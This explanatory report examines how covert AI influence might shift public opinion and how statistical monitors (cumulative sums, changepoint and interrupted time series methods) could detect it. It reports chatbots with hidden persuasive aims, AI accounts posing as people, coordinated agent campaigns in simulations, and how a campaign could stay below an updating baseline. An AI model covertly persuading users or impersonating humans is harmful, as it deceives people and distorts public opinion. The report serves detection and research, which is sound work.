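Poorly informed opinion can change abruptly, as American opinion on nuclear power did after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979. According to marieljohn's summary of Page and Shapiro's account, Americans got most of their information on the subject from government officials and did not know its dangers or full costs. Page and Shapiro treat this as a case in which officials had misled the public before the accident. If they are right, opinion shifted rapidly when the public stopped being misled, so an alarm triggered by rapid shifts would have gone off at the wrong time.

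### Generational replacement

A population's average opinion can change even if no individual changes theirs, as older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. The rate of this replacement limits how fast the average can change. If people spend about 60 years as adults, roughly 1.7% of the adult population dies each year and a similar share joins. Even if everyone who died had opposed a policy and everyone who joined supported it, support would rise by only about 1.7 percentage points a year.

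Cohort replacement changes a population's opinions slowly. Davis estimated its effect on 51 General Social Survey measures over about 19 years. The median change was 5.2 points, or less than 0.3 a year, and the largest was 14.7 points, or about 0.8 a year. Vaisey and Kiley likewise observe that such change must be slower than simple models of people learning from one another suggest. If a policy preference moves by several points in a month, the shift must therefore have some other cause.

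Generational replacement can also hide changes of mind. Over the same period, it made the public about 9 points more tolerant of homosexuality, while the generations already in the survey became about 8 points less tolerant. The average hardly moved, so a monitor that tracked only the average would have missed both changes.

Hout found that differences between generations were larger than changes over time on 69% of the 276 measures. Support for legalising marijuana was an exception. According to Hout, it rose from 36% in 2006 to 65% in 2018, or 2.4 points a year, which makes it one of the faster, lasting shifts in opinion on record. Hout attributes the rise mainly to change within generations, whereas Kiley and Vaisey, whose panels ended in 2014, credited generational replacement. The speed of the rise supports Hout's explanation. Replacement cannot shift opinion by more than 1.7 points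 a year, so it could have produced at most 20 of the 29 points, and only if everyone leaving the population had opposed legalisation and everyone joining had supported it.

Researchers disagree about gay rights too. Hout finds that Americans came to accept same-sex marriage mainly through generational replacement, with a modest rise over time among people born since 1960. But Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, describe gay rights as an apparent exception to the rule that most change comes from replacement. They compared 56 survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020, and found that replacement seemed to matter more for subjects people find hard to discuss. A fast shift in private opinion on such a subject would therefore be more unusual than one on an easier subject.

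### People who wait for others

What people say in public can change much faster than their private opinions. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how, using choices such as whether to join a riot or strike. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten people are deciding whether to criticise a policy in public, and each has a threshold, which is the number of critics they need to see before they speak up. The thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks up, but nobody else is willing to act after seeing only one critic, so the process stops. If one of the two people with a threshold of 2 had a threshold of 1 instead, that person would join the first critic. Those two would be enough for the remaining person with a threshold of 2, and so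 on until all ten had spoken.

The average threshold in the group fell only from 4.6 to 4.5, so a poll of average willingness to speak would hardly have detected the change. Greater average willingness also doesn't guarantee a larger response. If all ten people had a threshold of 1, they would be much readier to speak on average, but nobody would go first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) makes the same comparison with groups of 100.

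One AI account posing as a person could supply the missing critic in the example. The other people who joined in would be real and have their own reasons for criticising the policy. The size of a shift is therefore weak evidence of how large a covert effort was, or whether there was one.

Real populations may be less fragile than the example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko added randomness to each person's behaviour, so that people occasionally acted before reaching their threshold. Groups that would otherwise have stayed inactive could then start acting by chance, and the outcome depended more on how much people wanted to act. This effect was stronger in larger groups, so in a large population a planted critic may sometimes only bring forward a change that would have happened anyway.

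In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran explains why thresholds may be high even when many people agree. People can lose friends or a job for speaking honestly, so they may publicly support something they privately oppose. Kuran calls this preference falsification. Each person who speaks up makes it safer for the next, and a small event can start a chain of admissions that surprises even the people who take part. If 70% of a population privately opposes a government but only 10% says so, public opposition could rise by 60 percentage points without anyone changing their private opinion.

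A change in what people say would still count as a belief shift even if their private opinions stayed the same. An investigator could check whether private opinions changed too by comparing public posts with an anonymous survey. If criticism has risen sharply in the posts but barely changed in the survey, people have probably become more willing to speak, or fake accounts have inflated the count. The comparison fails if people were also afraid to answer the survey honestly.

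A persistent minority can also change what everyone else does. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, and both typed a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced confederates who kept using a different name.

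When confederates made up less than 25% of a group, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name by the final round. When confederates made up 25 to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, adding a single confederate was enough to make the new name spread.

Centola and colleagues do not regard 25% as universal. In earlier simulations the tipping point was 10%, and observers of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% or 40%. The experiment's participants also had no reason to prefer one name over another, and they were paid to agree. People who care about a political or moral question have reasons to resist, and few lose money each time they disagree with a stranger. The experiment is better evidence about slang, manners and what people feel able to say than about private convictions.

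The 25% figure might be easier to reach online than it sounds, because only some members of a community post. In a forum with 10,000 members of whom 300 are active, 100 AI accounts would make up 1% of the membership but 25% of the active accounts. Centola and colleagues suggest applying their findings to governments that place hidden supporters in online communities, as researchers have reported in China. Their confederates were a covert group of this kind, but sincere campaigners who refused to give way could have caused the same sudden change. An investigator could not tell from the shape of the curve which group was responsible.

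## How far AI systems have moved opinions

On most policy questions, American public opinion moves by about a point a year, while one person's answers can differ by 20 points or more between interviews for no lasting reason. An alarm can detect AI influence only if the effects of that influence stand out against one of these baselines. Many studies have measured the effects of single conversations with AI, and a 2026 field experiment measured the effects of eight weeks of everyday chatbot use.

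### Effects of a single conversation

The largest set of measurements comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports 76,977 responses from British adults across three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers had told each model which side to argue. The discussions covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side.

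A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people by about 7 points, 3 or 4 fewer than a conversation with the same model. Covert accounts on social media mostly have to rely on even shorter posts. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive features they had tested would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed with the statement.

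Opinions about famous politicians moved less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues. In the first, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because fewer voters had settled views on it. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

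Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief chats moved potential voters in all three countries toward the candidate they had liked less.

An earlier experiment tested whether AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which is reputed to be almost impossible to change. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory to explain it and their evidence to GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%.

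A follow-up, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect. In it, 955 people talked with an AI about either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. Their confidence fell by 10 points, or about 12%, for the conspiracy theories and by 5 points for the other beliefs. The effect was about the same whether participants were told they were talking to an AI or to an expert, whom many took to be human. Posing as a person may therefore make an AI account little more persuasive, though it may still get people to read what the account posts.

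Experiments in 2026 measured behaviour as well as stated opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour among 14,779 British adults. Models tried to persuade them to support one of eight causes, for instance by signing a real petition with their name and email address. A monitor could therefore look for sudden rises in signatures or donations as well as sudden shifts in poll answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than highly paid human persuaders, including elite debaters, across 18,978 conversations.

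### How unevenly people move

An average shift of 9.4 points could mean that everyone moved by 9.4 points, or that a quarter of people moved by nearly 38 and the rest did not move. The size of the shift does seem to vary widely between people. In the 2026 conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, about a sixth of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by more than three times the average.

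People who start out opposed usually have the most room to move. Someone whose agreement is already 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points. This may partly explain why initial opponents in the British experiments moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. Lin and colleagues also found that their chatbots were more persuasive with a candidate's opponents than with supporters.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* reports an experiment in which 304 Americans judged statements before and after reading an AI's response. It measured separately whether people moved toward the other side and whether they switched to it. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed people's minds most. Highly confident responses also changed the strength of people's beliefs but caused fewer reversals. In surprisingly many cases, people moved away from the AI's position, often because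 they had misunderstood which side it was on.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) has the clearest figure on changing sides. In one part of the experiment, a chatbot openly argued against a person's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. After a single conversation, the share of people on the chatbot's side was 21 percentage points higher than in a control group. This figure counts neutral answers as opposition to the payment, so some of these people had only moved between neutral and support.

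In the same experiment, the average answer moved by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about 12% of the distance from one end to the other. The share of supporters moved by 21 percentage points because many people were close to the dividing line. Monitoring a yes-or-no question can therefore show a jump nearly twice as large as monitoring the average rating.

Even a strong effect is hard to distinguish from noise in a single person. In the earlier example of a 100-point question with a reliability of 0.9, an alarm that flagged anyone who moved by 9.4 points or more in a given direction would flag about 20% of people the AI had never spoken to. If a conversation moved everyone by exactly 9.4 points, the alarm would still miss half of them. Experiments can measure the effect only because they average over hundreds or thousands of people.

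### How much of the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the same share of the 9.4-point average survived, 3.4 to 3.9 points would remain. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month. By contrast, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the 20% reduction in conspiracy belief was still present two months later.

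After a month, most of the shift in opinion on political issues had disappeared, as the settled dispositions model predicts. But a third or more of it remained, which looks like the kind of lasting change that is rare in panel surveys.

Because the effect fades, the timing of measurements matters. A monthly poll might be taken after most of the effect had gone. A daily poll could record both the jump and the decline, but the curve would resemble a rally after a news event. A monitoring system that raised an alarm only for lasting shifts would have to detect a change of only about 3 or 4 points out of the original 9.

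### Open persuasion with facts

Many of these shifts came from open persuasion. Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The models also relied heavily on factual claims. In the British experiments, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some methods based on psychology, such as appealing to a listener's moral values, did worse than the second instruction. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

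*Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026), a commentary on the same research, quotes Lin and colleagues as attributing their results to "politely providing relevant facts and evidence" rather than to skilled manipulation. The 2024 conspiracy experiment is an even clearer case of persuasion through facts. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims as true and none as false.

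However, a model that argues with facts can still mislead. Across the British experiments, 81% of the claims rated were accurate, but with the most persuasive combinations of features, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims did not seem to cause the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered, whether or not they were true. The size of a shift is therefore weak evidence of whether the argument behind it was honest.

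### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In most persuasion experiments, a person and a chatbot discuss one political topic. Velez and colleagues instead measured what happens when a chatbot that people use for their own purposes has a hidden aim. They built a service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income over the next eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and 632 of them had a single open conversation at the end.

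The hidden persuasion moved support for the payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The margin of error puts the smaller figure between −1.6 and 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. On a more sensitive index that combined three questions, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to be statistically significant, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

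Participants also answered one of the questions every week. Velez and colleagues could not detect a difference between the groups in any of the seven weekly surveys, even with more than 2,300 respondents each time and a randomised control group, which a pollster or platform would lack.

This is partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden group had heard about a basic income from the chatbot. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned the policy in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

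The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely made its argument, but even among the people it reached, the estimate was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most chances to bring it up had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. A passing mention is probably too weak to change many minds. In a hidden conversation, the sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

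Users in the hidden group did, however, rate the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, nearly four times the effect on their opinions about the policy. They were also less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. In this experiment, asking users whether the chatbot seemed biased would have been a better test for manipulation than measuring their beliefs. But the participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so ordinary users might be less suspicious.

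The result does not rule out larger effects from other kinds of hidden persuasion. Smith and colleagues' participants, for example, came for advice on the matter in which the chatbot had a hidden interest, so it did not have to wait for the subject to come up. Velez and colleagues also gave their chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. But they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, both of which should have made persuasion easier. They cancelled a planned second survey because the effect was so small, so whether it lasted is unknown.

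In an earlier test in the same project, researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably to half of them. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A chatbot can evidently persuade people without arguing openly if the conversation is about the subject in question.

### A simulated population

Experiments that test people separately don't measure how they later influence one another. A simulation by He and colleagues included this influence, using 200 language models to play human forum users and 80 more to act as coordinated AI agents. Each simulated user received a starting opinion based on a real Reddit user's posts. The agents then argued for 50 rounds against the opinion most users started with. Another model labelled each post as for, against or unclear (stance detection).

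The results depended on the topic. Compared with a run without agents, the share taking the agents' side rose by 33.2 percentage points on capitalism, 21.5 on Brexit, 12.5 on abortion and 0.5 on feminism. The larger effects would be visible in almost any poll. In some runs the shift outlasted the agents. When they left after 30 of the 50 rounds, the opposing share on abortion still finished 5.5 points above its normal level, and when they left after 10 rounds it finished 1 point above. If real populations behaved like this, investigators could find that opinion had changed but find no active accounts to explain it.

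The "people" in these simulations were language models instructed to imitate people, so no human changed an opinion. The imitation was imperfect. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.68 for adopting the opinions that He and colleagues had assigned them. They also seem far too easy to persuade. In one run with 50 simulated people, a single agent whose posts everyone could see raised the opposing share from 10.4% to 42.9%. Real forums often have one persistent dissenter, but other members rarely adopt that person's view.

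The measurements have weaknesses too. On Brexit, 81% of the simulated people ended the agent-free run with no clear position in their posts. They may have been undecided or just writing about something else. The effects may also vary from run to run. He and colleagues describe the 5.5-point rise on abortion as equivalent to the effect of agents that stayed for all 50 rounds, but in their main experiment those agents produced a rise of 12.5 points.

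The proportion of agents was also high. They made up 80 of the 280 participants, or 29%, slightly above the tipping point in Centola and colleagues' naming experiment. With only 5 or 20 agents among 200 simulated people, the effect was undetectable. The simulation shows that peer influence could amplify a campaign, but its percentages are not estimates for any real public.

### From individual effects to a national poll

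Persuasion experiments measure effects on the people an AI reaches. A national poll also includes everyone else, whose opinions dilute the effect. If nobody passes the influence on, the shift in the national average is

share of people reached × average effect on them × fraction of the effect that remains

Suppose a campaign reaches 5% of voters and moves them by 4 points, which is more than Lin and colleagues found in the American presidential race. The national average moves by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points. If a third of the effect remains after a month, the shift is then less than 0.07 points. Polls cannot measure changes that small, because chance differences in who answers move the results by many times more. Yet 0.2 points could decide a very close election, so a campaign could succeed without polls detecting it.

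Running the calculation backwards shows how much reach a visible jump in opinion would require. The table does this for two thresholds from the earlier baselines. The first is a rise of 2.5 points, which over a year was faster than 94% of the steady trends in the General Social Survey and within a month would be very unusual. The second is a change of 6 points, roughly what Page and Shapiro needed to rule out chance in the polls they compared.

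| Effect on each person reached | Reach needed for a 2.5-point jump | Reach needed for a 6-point jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point: eight weeks of hidden persuasion (Velez and colleagues) | Impossible | Impossible |
| 3 points: conversation about a US presidential candidate (Vargiu and Nai) | 83% of the public | Impossible |
| 9.4 points: average conversation about a British political issue (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 27% | 64% |
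| 15.9 points: estimate for the most persuasive AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 16% | 38% |
| 21 points: open conversation about a basic income (Velez and colleagues) | 12% | 29% |

The figures from Velez and colleagues count people who changed sides, while the others are points on a 0-to-100 scale, so the rows are only roughly comparable. All of them assume that the campaign reaches everyone at about the same time and that the poll follows immediately. If a campaign reached 27% of the public evenly over a year, with an effect of 9.4 points each, it would add about 0.2 points a month even if none of the effect faded, which would look like an ordinary trend. A jump would require more than a quarter of the population to have a nine-minute political conversation with a persuasive AI within a few weeks.

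There is little sign that AI conversations about politics happen on that scale. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, of American conversations in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of them, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. Politics and social issues, broadly defined, came up in 5.75%. On the researchers' own service, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

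The share of people reached by a subject can be much higher than the share of conversations about it. If 0.51% of conversations are on the subject, a person who has 200 conversations with a chatbot before an election will have about one on it. In the same way, a basic income could come up in 3.4% of conversations and still reach 60% of the hidden group. But frequent use doesn't make brief mentions any longer. The people who raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views are often the hardest to change.

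A company that altered a popular chatbot would have the greatest reach. If 40% of adults used the chatbot and it had the same effect as the hidden persuasion on basic income, national support would move by 0.4 points over eight weeks. Even at the top of the margin of error, 3.7 points per user, it would move by 1.5 points. It is uncertain whether covert social media accounts change opinions at all. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether these campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question.

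Rival campaigns would make a jump in average opinion even less likely. Olejnik expects everyone involved in elections and referendums to use persuasive AI soon. If two sides each reached 20% of voters with equal skill, thousands of people might change their minds in each direction while the average stayed the same.

The shift could be larger than the calculation suggests. People whom an AI persuades may persuade their friends, or their public statements may encourage others to speak up, as in Granovetter's threshold model. A campaign could also concentrate on a small population. With enough accounts or conversations to reach 5% of a country of 100 million adults, it could instead reach everyone in one region of 5 million. With an effect of 4 points, the regional average would move by 4 points and the national average still by 0.2. A monitor would see the regional shift only if someone was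 polling that region on that question before and after the campaign.

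## Finding an abrupt shift in a series of opinion measurements

A campaign that persuades a few percent of voters may move the national average by only a fraction of a point. To detect a shift, a monitor has to turn raw polls or posts into a series of comparable readings, estimate how much those readings vary by chance, and apply a rule for when to raise an alarm. The monitor can miss a real shift at any of these stages, or mistake an artifact of the measurements for one.

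### Sampling error

Pollsters interview only part of the population, so two polls on the same day will usually give slightly different results. In a random sample of n people, the typical size of this chance variation, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who support the policy. For 1,000 people and support near 50%, it is 1.6 points. Chance affects both polls in a comparison, so the standard error of the difference is larger, about 2.2 points. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which takes 1.96 standard errors. Two polls of 1,000 people must therefore differ by about 4.4 points.

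Even a real shift of 4.4 points would pass this test only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. For a gap of 0.2 points to be significant, each poll would need about 480,000 respondents.

Weighting widens a poll's margin of error. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes the result depend more on fewer people. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre, surveyed 500 Americans who had used large language models. The margin of error would have been about 4.4 points either way without weighting, but weighting multiplied the variance by 1.37 and widened the margin to 5.1 points. The same increase in variance would raise the smallest statistically significant gap between two polls of 1,000 people from 4.4 to 5.1 points.

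### The cumulative sum

A comparison of two polls ignores the rest of the series. Several readings in a row that are slightly too high can be stronger evidence of a change than one reading that is much too high. Factories have long used this principle to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives the cumulative-sum rule for detecting a rise:

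Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

Here yₜ is the distance of the latest reading from the normal level, in standard deviations, and k is a small amount that the monitor subtracts at each reading. C starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit, h. A second sum, with the sign of yₜ reversed, detects falls.

Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that k should be half the size of the shift that is most important to detect. Ordinary fluctuations then tend to cancel out, while a lasting shift larger than k pushes the sum upward. The sum never goes below zero, because a negative total would only mean that recent readings had looked normal, and it would delay the response to a later rise.

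Suppose support for a policy is normally 50% and weekly readings have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is roughly right for a weighted poll of 1,000 people. With k = ½ and h = 5, the monitor subtracts 1 point each week and raises an alarm when the sum passes 10 points. The table applies the rule to eight invented readings.

| Week | Support | Difference from 50% | After subtracting 1 | Cumulative sum |
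|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | +2 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 49% | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 53% | +3 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 54% | +4 | +3 | 5 |
| 6 | 52% | +2 | +1 | 6 |
| 7 | 54% | +4 | +3 | 9 |
| 8 | 53% | +3 | +2 | 11 (alarm) |

No two readings in the table differ by a statistically significant amount. The alarm comes from five high readings in a row. The sum also gives a rough date and size for the shift. The sum was last at zero in week 3, so the rise probably began in week 4, and support has averaged 53.2% since then.

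An exponentially weighted moving average works similarly. Each week the monitor might add 20% of the new reading to 80% of the previous average, so older readings gradually lose influence. With a limit that gives the same false alarm rate, this rule would have raised the alarm in week 7, one week earlier.

The next table converts figures from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* to this example. It shows the average number of weeks before an alarm when opinion has not changed and after lasting shifts of different sizes. The single-reading rule raises an alarm when one reading is more than 6 points (three standard deviations) from normal.

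| Lasting shift | Single-reading rule | Cumulative sum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 1 point | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 2 points | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 4 points | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 6 points | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The cumulative sum detects a 2-point shift about four times as fast as the single-reading rule, with fewer false alarms. The single-reading rule is slightly faster only for very large shifts, so a monitor could run both.

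A lower limit lets the cumulative sum detect shifts sooner, but it also causes more false alarms. Reducing h from 5 to 4 would shorten the average wait for a 2-point shift from 10.4 weeks to 8.4, but false alarms would come every 168 weeks on average instead of every 465. When there is already reason for suspicion, for example because a platform has just found covert accounts discussing the topic, starting the sum halfway to the limit is a more efficient way to gain speed. With h still at 5, this shortens the wait to 6.4 weeks and reduces the average time to a false alarm only to 430 weeks.

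All these delays hold only if the shift lasts. Most of the effect of a political conversation with an AI fades within a month, so a 4-point jump could shrink to less than 2 points before the sum reaches its limit. The figures also hold only if each reading is independent. If a pollster publishes a rolling average of the last four weeks, one unusual sample raises four readings in a row, and false alarms become more common.

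### Slow drift

Suppose a covert campaign raises support for a policy by 0.2 points a week, or about 10 points a year. That is much faster than nearly all the steady trends in American surveys. A test that compares each week's poll with the previous one would flag only gaps of at least 4.4 points, while the campaign would produce an average gap of 0.2. The test would therefore raise alarms hardly more often than it would without the campaign.

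A cumulative sum detects the drift because it compares every reading with the same normal level. In the example above, without chance variation, the alarm would come in week 15, when support had risen by 3 points. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes detecting gradual shifts as the main use of this rule. In a real case, NIST, the American standards agency, repeatedly weighed a reference kilogram to check its equipment, and the measurements shifted slightly after 1985. Only a few points crossed the limits of a chart that tests each reading separately, but a weighted average crossed its limits many times.

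The advantage disappears if the monitor keeps updating its baseline. If it compares each poll with the average of the previous eight weeks, a rise of 0.2 points a week produces a gap of only 0.9 points. That is less than the 1 point the rule subtracts, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Organisers who knew about the eight-week average could keep a campaign below the limit indefinitely.

But a monitor that never updates the normal level will eventually flag ordinary social change. If opinion moved 1.1 points a year, the average speed of a steady trend in the General Social Survey, the sum would reach its limit after about a year and a half. Subtracting the expected trend from each reading first avoids this. But if the covert campaign had already begun when the monitor estimated that trend, the baseline would include the campaign's effect.

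### The probability that a change has occurred

The cumulative sum gives a yes-or-no answer. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, introduced a method that calculates a probability instead. A change point is the moment at which the process that generates the readings changes, and the number of readings since the last one is the run length. The method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all when a new reading arrives:

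1. For each run length, it calculates how probable the new reading was, using only the readings in that run. Call this number π.
2. It multiplies the probability of each run length by π and by 1 − H, where H is the hazard rate, the chance of a change point at any given step. This is the weight for the run continuing.
3. It multiplies the same probabilities by π and by H, and adds up the results. This is the weight for a new run beginning.
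4. It divides every weight by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

If opinion has shifted, a short run predicts the new readings better than a long run that includes the old ones, so probability moves from the long run to the short one.

Suppose the monitor of the same eight readings knows that the normal level is 50%, expects a change about once in 100 weeks, and assumes that new levels follow a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Allowing for at most one change in the eight weeks, the probability that one has occurred is 2% after week 4, 9% after week 5, 11% after week 6, 40% after week 7 and 64% after week 8. If there was a change, it most likely started in week 4.

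These probabilities are easier to interpret than a cumulative sum of 11, but they depend on the assumed hazard rate. If that rate were only one change per 500 weeks, the probability after week 8 would be 26%. Records of past opinion, where they exist, are the natural source for the hazard rate.

Adams and MacKay tested their method on measurements from drilling a well, daily stock market returns and the dates of coal mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero at points that matched the visible jumps. In the stock market data, they tracked how much prices fluctuated instead of their average level. A monitor could likewise look for weeks in which opinion became more volatile even though the average stayed the same. The method assumes that readings within a run vary around a constant level, so it may divide a slow drift into several small steps or give no clear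 date for it.

### When the date is already known

Sometimes investigators know when a suspected cause began. Adams and MacKay's coal mining data, for example, run from 1851 to 1962, and their chart marks the year 1887, when Britain introduced new mining regulations. Their method looks for changes without using that date. An interrupted time series analysis starts from the date and measures whether the series changed there:

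yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ

In this equation, yₜ is support in week t, and T is the week in which the suspected cause began. D is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The starting level is a, the existing trend is b, and random error is e. The two quantities of interest are c, the sudden jump at T, and d, the change in the trend afterwards.

Suppose support had been rising by 0.1 points a week and had reached 42% when a covert network began posting. If the old trend had continued, support would be 43% ten weeks later. If it is actually 46%, it has risen 3 points more than the trend predicts. A large c would mean most of that extra rise came at once, and a large d would mean it built up gradually. This analysis can therefore detect a slow campaign as well as an abrupt one.

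Investigators must choose which date to test before looking at the opinion data. If they first find the largest jump and then test for a change there, the result will look significant far too often. Another event in the same week could also explain the jump. A comparison series, such as answers to the same question in a region that the network did not target, helps check for this. If opinion rose equally in both places, the network was probably not the cause.

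### Monitoring many topics

A monitor that doesn't know what a covert campaign will be about has to watch many topics. Suppose it checks 200 topics every week, with a test that gives a false alarm 1% of the time. A false alarm here means an alarm when opinion has not changed at all, which is only one kind of false positive. Over a year, the monitor should expect

200 × 52 × 0.01 = 104

false alarms, or two a week. In any given week, the chance of at least one is 87%. Even the cumulative sum, with one false alarm per topic every nine years or so, would produce about 22 a year across 200 topics.

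The simplest correction is to make each test stricter. To expect only one false alarm a year, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per check. For two unweighted polls of 1,000 people, the gap that triggers an alarm would rise from 5.8 to 8.7 points. Few plausible campaigns would produce a national shift that large. Watching fewer topics allows a lower threshold, but this helps only if the monitor correctly guesses which topics a campaign will target.

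Another approach is to flag a shift only when separate pairs of polls from two pollsters both pass the 1% test in the same week. Across 200 topics, chance alone would produce this about once a year. But this works only if the pollsters' errors are independent, and errors caused by who answers polls often aren't. If one survey covers many topics, an unusual group of respondents can also shift the results on dozens of them at once.

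### Phantom swings

Barack Obama seemed to lose many voters after debating Mitt Romney on 3 October 2012. His 51–42 lead in Pew Research surveys in mid-September became a 46–46 tie in early October. Romney led in nine of the twelve polls conducted in the week after the debate. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) concluded that most of this movement was a phantom swing, an apparent change in opinion caused by a change in who answers the polls.

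Pew's respondents also said how they had voted in 2008. In the three weeks between the two surveys, the share who recalled voting for Obama fell from 47% to 42%, and the share who recalled voting for his opponent, John McCain, rose from 32% to 37%. Since the votes themselves could not have changed, either people had begun to remember them differently or the October sample contained more Republicans.

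To find out which, Gelman and colleagues used a survey on the Xbox gaming platform that the same people could answer repeatedly. They analysed 83,283 people who had taken part before the debate. After adjusting for age, sex, race, education and state, as most pollsters do, they found that Obama's support fell by 6 points in four days. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and 2008 vote, which people had reported when they joined, the fall was only 2 to 3 points. About 0.5% of people switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% switched the other way.

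The Xbox sample was 93% male, but a panel run by the research organisation RAND gave a similar result. RAND paid panel members for each interview, and about 80% responded, compared with fewer than 10% in Pew's polls. Obama's share of support for the two candidates fell only to 51% in the RAND panel, while in Pew's polls it fell from 55% to 48%.

A small change in people's willingness to answer a poll can produce a large swing in its results. Suppose a population is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 90% of each party supports its own candidate. If 10% of each party answers the poll, the Democrat's measured support is 50%. If Democrats then become discouraged and only 8% of them answer the next poll, that figure falls by 4.4 points to 45.6%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

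Phantom swings may explain some of the wide movements in earlier campaigns that make voting intentions look changeable. Researchers disagree about how common phantom swings are. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016), Gelman's blog post about that year's party conventions, says that each candidate's supporters became more likely to answer polls after their own party's convention. Mystery Pollster's *Another 'Phantom Swing'?* (2019), which examines a possible case from the 2018 campaign, calls such episodes "very rare".

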